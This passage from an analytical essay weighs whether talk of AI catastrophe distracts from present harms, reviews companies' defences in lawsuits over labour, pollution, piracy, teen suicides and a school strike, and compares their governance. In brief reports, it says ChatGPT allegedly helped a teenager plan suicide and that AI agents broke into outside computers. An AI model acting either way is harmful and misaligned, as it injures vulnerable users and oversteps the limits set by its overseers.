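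The evidence on companies is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, so companies do respond to present failures that embarrass them. They may still talk less about present harms than about future ones. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counts almost 700 uses of "safe" or "safety" on OpenAI's website in the peak year, and no more than seven uses of "ethics" in any year. But a company can use "safety" for protecting children as well as for preventing extinction, so the count shows only which word OpenAI prefers.

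The main example involving politicians is from California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. So lawmakers in that state, at least, did not ignore present harms. But the critics' complaint is partly about time, and legislators spent months on SB 1047, which never became law. The outcome does not show what they would otherwise have done with that time.

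Swoboda and colleagues' main objection to the other premise is that more attention to one subject need not leave less for another. They cite a 2023 analysis that found that searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, the effort a laboratory puts into removing biased material from its training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

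They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. This is a fair judgment of the evidence critics have offered, but under their reconstruction of the argument, critics have to show more than they need to. Any one of the four effects would be enough if it took resources from work on present harms. Steady interest in AI ethics doesn't settle the matter either, because interest might have grown faster without talk of catastrophe. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues the opposite side but has the same problem. He lists misallocated resources, favourable treatment of big companies and a resigned public as observable results of talk about extinction, without comparing them with what would have happened without it.

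### Money, experts and time

The critics' best reply is that budgets, expertise and political agendas are limited even if public concern is not. If a foundation has $10 million for AI and gives $8 million to research on extinction, it has $2 million left for everything else, however worried its directors are about discrimination.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue on behalf of AlgorithmWatch that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of debate. They would put democratic control and human rights first, through work such as investigating data centres, labour conditions and chatbots that mislead voters. They accept that research on present dangers and research on future ones could in principle support each other. They think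 this no longer holds when longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, because the result outweighs any present harm.

That objection works against strong longtermism, which is roughly how Loi and colleagues define longtermism in general. But it would not end the competition for money, because someone who gives no weight to future generations could still put extinction first for the sake of people alive today. Loi and colleagues have a better answer. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, make governments less able to cooperate, and so lead more slowly to catastrophe. They admit that this needs more research, but if it is right, even a strong longtermist has a reason to fund work on present harms.

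The funding figures are large but do not show what the money displaced. Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, but that number comes from a 2023 forum post and omits any later funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 press report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600 million. Whether such sums reduced funding for work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. If Open Philanthropy had not funded AI safety research, it might well have bought more malaria nets. In that case, the funding left poor people with no connection to AI worse off, but not a group that audits facial recognition. The critics' case is stronger for a foundation that had already set aside a fixed sum for AI. Comparing its grants before and after 2023 with those of similar foundations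 that never took up extinction risk would show whether work on present harms lost money.

Definitions can also draw attention away from present harms without anyone intending it. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define the field as only or mainly about catastrophe. If reviewers for an "AI safety" funding programme understand the phrase that way, they might decide that a psychologist's proposal to study how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers is off-topic, although most parents would call that safety. The paper instead proposes a field with no sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others.

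Academic journals show less sign that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found only 81 peer-reviewed papers that focused on AI and existential risk. A literature that small can hardly have displaced much other research. But they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and they found little in the 81 papers about infrastructure, politics or the power of big technology companies.

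The evidence about people is weaker. Loi and colleagues found that on 29 August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. One day's advertisements do not show how many people already do each kind of work. Loi and colleagues also describe how a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's year of forums on AI. This is good evidence of access to lawmakers, but to show distraction, a critic would have to compare the subjects that Heinrich and his colleagues took up with those they would probably have chosen without such advisers.

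Calling talk of catastrophe a "distraction" implies that catastrophe matters less than present harms, and even proof that one subject had displaced the other would not show that it does. If the danger is as great as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic believes, a regulator who moves staff from hiring software to dangerous models may be making a sensible choice. In November 2025, El Louadi argued that the danger was pure speculation, partly because no AI had shown strategic awareness or sustained self-improvement. That argument is much weaker now, because within a year AI agents had broken into outside computers and AI was speeding up the development of its successors. A critic who grants that the danger is real has to argue instead about proportions, such as how many of a regulator's hundred investigators should work on extinction and how many on hiring software.

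## When AI companies are accused of harm, do they appeal to the future?

Executives who want to excuse a harm by pointing to the future have most reason to do so when they face a lawsuit or questions from a reporter. AI companies have faced lawsuits or press questions over low pay in Kenya, gas turbines near Memphis, pirated books, the deaths of teenagers and the bombing of a school. Executives' remarks on stage are better evidence of what they are happy to tell an audience, but the companies' formal defences carry more weight because lawyers choose arguments that could win and a court can punish them for false statements.

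### Data labelling in Kenya

OpenAI needed people to label examples of violent and sexual text so that it could train a filter to recognise such material. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Some described child abuse, murder and torture in detail. TIME's *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer* reported that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour.

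The pay is well established because TIME reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents. Business Today Kenya reports that Naftali Wambalo, a labeller with a degree in mathematics, later told CBS he had earned less than $2 before tax. The evidence of psychological injury comes mostly from the workers, one of whom described recurring visions. Sama said it offered counselling, and that comparable American pay would be $30 to $45 an hour. According to BigDATAwire, workers replied that productivity demands made the counselling hard to use, and two said managers had refused them individual sessions.

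OpenAI's statement to TIME began with its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI called classifying harmful material "a necessary step" towards keeping such material out of its training data, and said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. The need to classify the material explains why somebody had to read the passages, but not why that person was paid less than $2 an hour. TIME put the three contracts at about $200,000, which covers 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour, so doubling the labellers' pay would have cost $32,000 at most.

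Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, after a second project brought in graphic images, some of them illegal. OpenAI blamed the illegal images on a miscommunication. The early end spared the labellers more of this material, but they also lost the work.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI has run gas turbines without air permits at two sites near Memphis. At the first, it ran as many as 35, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation that is now suing it. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, it built a power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) counted 18 mobile turbines there in the summer of 2025 and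 57 a year later. By October there were 69, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

The NAACP's complaint, filed in April 2026, estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. For the larger fleet, it estimated more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. These figures are not measurements of the air in the neighbourhood. The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

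The NAACP asked for an order to stop the turbines, saying that its members were losing sleep, spending less time in their gardens and worrying about their lungs, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*. xAI replies that the area meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring shows no violations. An area can meet those standards even if the air is bad on the street nearest the turbines, but no court has yet found that the turbines made anybody ill. The case that they make noise and add to health risks is stronger than the case that they have caused disease.

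xAI's first formal defence was legal. It argued that the turbines were mobile and so needed no permit, that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Mississippi's regulator had accepted that a turbine on a flatbed trailer was mobile, and she did not.

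xAI resisted a shutdown by pointing to the people who use its products today. It told the court in August that a sudden loss of power would "inflict catastrophic harms" on the company and on hundreds of millions of users, because its chatbot, Grok, would largely stop working. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026) quotes the filing. In October xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" and that a shutdown would cost billions of dollars, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

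The Justice Department went further, saying in a filing that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, added a military version of the race argument, that without improvements to Grok the military would struggle to "keep pace with adversaries". Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, promised thousands of jobs. These claims are mostly about the present, partly because a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction before trial weighs the harm to each side and to the public. xAI's lawyers therefore had to list what people would lose immediately.

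On 19 October, Judge Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the suit. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported that four days later the government asked her to declare that the case could not proceed over its objection. xAI has agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027 and is replacing them with a permanent plant of 41 turbines. The state approved a permit for that plant in March, but the NAACP and two local groups have appealed, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Brown had not yet ruled on the shutdown when she let the case proceed. If the dispute lasts until next summer, xAI may already have removed the temporary turbines, and it will have had the power it wanted without having to win the case.

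### Anthropic's pirated books

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and three authors sued it in 2024. The facts are better established than those in the other four disputes because Judge William Alsup set them out in a June 2025 ruling that drew on the company's own records. He held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises the distinction.

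Anthropic's formal defence was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission, especially when the copy serves a new purpose. Trade associations supporting its appeal warned that the case could damage American competitiveness. Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei had internally called the "legal/practice/business slog".

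When Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025, its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, first pointed out that the court had found its training lawful. She then said that Anthropic remained committed to safe AI that helps people "advance scientific discovery". This is a near-term benefit, and she wasn't using it to excuse harm, since she mentioned it while announcing that Anthropic would pay.

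The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gave final approval in July to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Authors and publishers get about $3,000 a book, and they have claimed 91 percent of the 482,000 books covered, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) noted that several people have appealed. The sum is a record for copyright but a thousandth of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares in November, so a company that expected to pay that much might still have decided that piracy was worth it.

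### Deaths of young chatbot users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. A court can check the chat logs to see what each side wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether the conversations caused his death.

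OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They also blamed his breach of the terms of use and, in a passage Futurism quoted, his "misuse" of the product. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reported that they also invoked Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reported.

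OpenAI does not appeal to the future in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It promises to keep improving its technology "in line with our mission", but does not use the mission to excuse any harm.

Altman came closer to appealing to the future in a TED talk in April 2025, when he said that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Adam died the same day, and his father, Matthew, asked "low stakes for who?" when he repeated the remark to a Senate subcommittee that September.

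Altman's reasoning does appeal to the future. It holds that engineers learn from the mistakes of today's weaker models how to prevent worse mistakes by stronger ones, which implies that harm to people now helps to protect people later. Those later victims could already be alive, so the argument is about preventing catastrophe rather than about distant generations. But Altman was describing a general policy, not responding to a particular death, and OpenAI's lawyers do not seem to have used the argument against the Raines. Altman was less defensive than his lawyers in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He guessed that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT before killing themselves and said the company had probably failed to save them.

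In a later case, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. His father, Charbel, raised AI's future benefits himself. He accepts them but denies that they require the harm. AI "will help cure cancer and raise human productivity", he said in a statement carried by LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), "so what is the purpose of it engaging with children?"

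After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that in February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o, which critics found too agreeable, from its consumer app. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families in San Francisco who were still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

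### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program that gathers intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

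Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They blamed old intelligence, a rushed plan, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. Retired General David Petraeus, who was not involved, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

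Claude's part is even less certain. The Slovenian news report *Grok sodeloval pri napadih na 2000 ciljev v Iranu* reports that Claude originally powered Maven. The government ended its contract with Anthropic in late February because the company would not allow fully autonomous attacks or mass surveillance of Americans, but acknowledged that it kept using Claude during the war. Stanley said under oath that Maven also used Grok in the same operation, which hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Nobody has publicly established which model, if either, handled the file on the school.

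Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Human approval may be a weak safeguard, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and an officer working at that pace may have little choice but to trust what the software shows. Amodei's statement that he did not know Claude's role may be honest, but it means the head of the company cannot tell whether its product contributed to the deaths of 123 children.

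Palantir has since built tools that recheck old intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In the Mississippi case, the government has cited the same Iran operation as proof that the military needs Grok and therefore the turbines.

### The bet on climate

Climate change is the strongest test of the accusation, because executives have openly said that future AI will repair the harm. But carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so it harms future people too, and nobody can simply count their welfare in AI's favour.

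Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued for more data centres at an energy summit in Washington in autumn 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, so he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Altman has also promised that AI will help with climate change, but without warning against limits on AI. In Tel Aviv in 2023, he said that climate change would not be particularly difficult for a really powerful superintelligence to address. "The Intelligence Age" (2024), an essay by Altman, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace.

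The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published figures in April 2025 that allow a rough check. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and generating that electricity released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The agency expected those emissions to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. But it estimated that wide use of existing AI tools, for example in power grids, factories and transport, could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. About a fifth of that saving would offset the expected data-centre emissions, and a little over a third would offset the higher figure.

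So Schmidt's bet is not absurd, but the agency warned that nothing currently ensures that people will adopt these tools widely, and that their effect could be marginal. The savings claimed so far are also hard to verify. Google estimated that its products helped other people avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, more than twice its own reported emissions, which had risen by about half since 2019. Those products include smart thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, not just advanced AI. The estimate also depends on a guess about what customers would otherwise have done.

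Schmidt also offered a false choice, because a government can limit a data centre's pollution without limiting its computing. xAI's permanent plant in Southaven will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. If it ran constantly at full power and released half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is typical of simple gas turbines, it would emit about 5 million tonnes a year. The same computers could run on cleaner electricity, though that might cost more or take longer to arrive. The AI tools that save energy in factories today do not need the turbines that power Grok.

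His remark fits the full accusation more closely than anything the companies said in the five disputes, but there is no evidence that it led a regulator to relax a rule.

### What the defences have in common

The table separates what companies argued formally from what their leaders said elsewhere. "Near-term benefits" are those expected within the lifetimes of people alive today.

| Dispute | Court filing or company statement | Leader's remark |
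|---|---|---|
| Data labelling in Kenya | Present benefits, with a mention of the mission; denial of responsibility | None found |
| xAI's turbines | Legality; denial of harm; present benefits; national security | None found |
| Pirated books | Legality; near-term benefits mentioned on settling | Convenience (Amodei, in private) |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Denial of responsibility; legality | Safer AI later (Altman) |
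| Minab | Denial of responsibility (Palantir) | A human decides; role unknown (Amodei) |
| Climate | Not examined | Near-term benefits (Schmidt, Altman) |

Nobody in the table weighed a present injury against the number of people yet to be born. OpenAI came closest when it referred to "all of humanity" in its answer about Kenya, a phrase that could include distant generations but does not mention them. Critics have much better evidence that companies invoke national security or today's users to avoid a rule. That evidence comes mainly from xAI, the company with the fewest ties to effective altruism.

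These cases became famous because of lawsuits and press investigations, so they are not a fair sample of how companies respond to complaints. The prospect of a cure for cancer is also irrelevant to a judge who must decide whether a turbine needs a permit, so a company's lawyer has little reason to mention it. The absence of appeals to future benefits in court is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe, or of what they tell a mayor who is considering a new data centre.

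Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how AI companies reply to accusations of harm. Such a study could start from a large list of accusations, collect every reply, and have readers classify the replies without knowing which company wrote them. Koçak and colleagues sorted arguments about AI from a podcast, and other researchers have counted words on OpenAI's website, but neither group looked at replies to accusations.

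OpenAI's lawyers do cite its mission when it helps them. Musk sued the company, accusing it of abandoning that mission, and OpenAI (2025) began its reply by saying that its one mission since 2015 had been to ensure that AGI "benefits all humanity". The mission was directly relevant to that case, but citing it against the Raines would have helped little and might have sounded callous.

A mission could still affect what staff and investors will tolerate, even if lawyers never mention it. The private messages that have become public mostly show other motives: money in Ilya Sutskever's 2017 email to Musk, competition in Amodei's message about Gulf investors, and convenience in his phrase about books. Jacob Coxon also cited competition when explaining why his colleagues at Anthropic carried on.

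That collection is small and lopsided because it consists of what litigants obtained and insiders chose to reveal. Better evidence would be a manager's reply to an employee's injury report saying that the mission matters more, or minutes showing that investors accepted a harm for that reason. The lawsuits over chatbots may produce such documents, since the families' lawyers can demand internal records and question executives under oath.

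## Do companies with a mission to benefit humanity answer for the harm they do?

If a trustee steals money he is holding for a child, the child can take him to court. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put somebody else's interests before one's own. But humanity as a whole can't sue to enforce that duty, and neither can people who haven't been born yet. Charitable gifts to "the poor" or "education" raise the same problem because they name nobody in particular. Charity law usually lets a state's attorney general sue on the public's behalf, but this helps only if the attorney general chooses to act.

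A director can also nearly always describe a decision as good for humanity, because almost any decision benefits someone, even if it harms others. A woman with asthma who lives beside a data centre can still sue over its pollution, because the company's mission does not exempt it from ordinary law, but she cannot enforce the mission itself. She could not enforce an ordinary company's purpose either. Critics who say a mission weakens accountability therefore need to show that it leaves her worse off than if the company had no mission.

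### Who could dismiss Sam Altman?

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and left its nonprofit board in charge. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, almost all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They complained in an open letter that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, resigned.

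OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff and investors could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Nobody who labelled data for OpenAI or used its products had comparable influence. The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, and according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check this.

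### The attorneys general and Musk

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both had authority over OpenAI because it was a charity and had to use its assets for its stated purpose.

They let a revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must leave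 shareholders' interests out, a rule that also appears in the company's certificate of incorporation, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

These are unusually strong conditions for an AI company, and two elected attorneys general can enforce them. Their weak point is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect. The attorneys general required at least two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, but gave OpenAI a year to comply. A parent whose child has been harmed cannot enforce the conditions and has to persuade an attorney general to act.

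Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission by suing in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had "stolen a charity". He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and that Musk's donations had come with no promise that it would stay a nonprofit. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had made the nonprofit far richer, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

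After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The case forced OpenAI to hand over hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and diaries, but it took one of the world's richest men, who also owned a competitor, to get that far.

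### Anthropic's shareholders, trustees and founders

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated public benefit, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

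That last group includes the woman with asthma, but under the same law directors owe her no duty because of her interest. Only shareholders may sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, so $2 million buys about 24,100 of them. Going public made these suits much easier to bring, because shareholders would otherwise need 2 percent of Anthropic, which was worth about $30 billion when it listed. OpenAI had not yet listed, so its shareholders needed the full 2 percent, or about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave it in the spring. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold.

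A shareholder who sued would probably lose. Suppose the directors read a report on asthma near a planned data centre and approve gas turbines without filters anyway. They have met their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

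The law has had some effect, mainly on what shareholders can demand. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation up for sale, unlike an ordinary company, does not have to get the highest reasonable price. Its directors could turn down a rich buyer they thought dangerous. The ruling gives directors more freedom but gives nobody outside the company new power over them.

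Anthropic acknowledges in its description of its governance that its corporate form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Its remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. In 2023 they chose one of the five. *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published by TheWrap that year, reported a spokesperson's statement that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and would not be able to even after it had chosen a majority of the board.

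The 2026 prospectus describes a board of seven. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three, with the founders controlling 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. So if the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, their three directors would need a fourth vote from a director whom the founders had helped to choose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

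Anthropic's founders vote as a group through a company called Founder LLC. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also uses a stock exchange exemption for "controlled companies" to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. It adds that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drugmaker Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

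The choice of trustees matters as much as their powers. In mid-2026 Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust's two AI safety experts had left. By November the trust had five trustees again, according to Boston 25 News. It lists its areas of expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no trustee is there to represent data labellers, authors or people who live near data centres.

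Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and warn investors of serious risks. Gadinis thinks this openness could do as much as the rest of the company's structure to hold it accountable. It will work better for some harms than for others, because securities law covers what would matter to an investor. The illness of 50 people near a turbine might not matter to an investor in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Public benefit corporations must also report on their mission, but only every two years and only to shareholders. They choose their own measures of success, and Delaware does not require an independent check of the results.

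### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google turned it down in 2021. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it was never legally binding. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, and in 2025 it dropped the promise without needing outside approval.

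xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose share sale in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the head | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board | Two attorneys general; shareholders with 2 percent |
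| Anthropic | The trust and the founders | The board | Shareholders with $2 million in shares |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet | Nobody; no binding mission |
| xAI | SpaceX, under Musk | SpaceX, under Musk | Nobody; no binding mission |

xAI has the weakest commitments of the four and the worst known record on permits. That is one company with an unusual owner, so it does not prove that a binding mission would have kept the turbines off. But it does count against the idea that companies need a noble purpose to avoid answering to people.

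### Has the mission protected leaders or exposed them?

OpenAI's founders used the mission to justify secrecy almost from the start. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should share the benefits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He argued that an unscrupulous person with enough computers might copy the work and build something unsafe. Musk replied "Yup". That risk is a sensible reason to withhold instructions for a dangerous system, but it doesn't justify hiding where a company got its books or how much its contractors pay.

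Restrictive staff agreements are weaker evidence for the critics than they first appear. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. This weakened accountability, since former staff are among the few people who know what a company has done. But OpenAI used a financial threat to keep staff silent, and when the terms became public, Altman called them embarrassing and did not defend them as good for humanity. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise.

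Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. That July one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them. Here the mission was a reason to change the company's own legal practice, though Anthropic did so only after the scandal at OpenAI had made such clauses notorious.

The critics' best example is Founder LLC. Anthropic justifies giving seven people 50.1 percent of the vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* quoted an open letter, published in the week of the share sale, that called the sale a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". The founders can reply that ordinary shareholders would mostly push for profit, and that protection from them makes it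 easier to cancel a dangerous product. That is true, but shareholders sometimes speak for people who are being harmed. At Meta, activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, over the company's resistance. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. A similar proposal at Anthropic would fail if the founders voted against it.

OpenAI's mission has given outsiders grounds to challenge the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's case, arguing that OpenAI had recruited them with the promise that the nonprofit would stay in control. That September, after the parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, had sued OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used the mission to press for the protection of teenagers. They told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and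 that they would enforce this. OpenAI had good reason to listen, because they were reviewing its restructuring at the time.

The difference between the two companies is mostly legal. OpenAI's purpose belonged to a charity, which had to answer to public officials. Anthropic has never been a charity, so its purpose mainly lets its directors accept lower profits. A critic who wants the word "humanity" to bind a company should care less about the wording than about whether an outsider can go to court to enforce it.

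### What would count the people harmed now?

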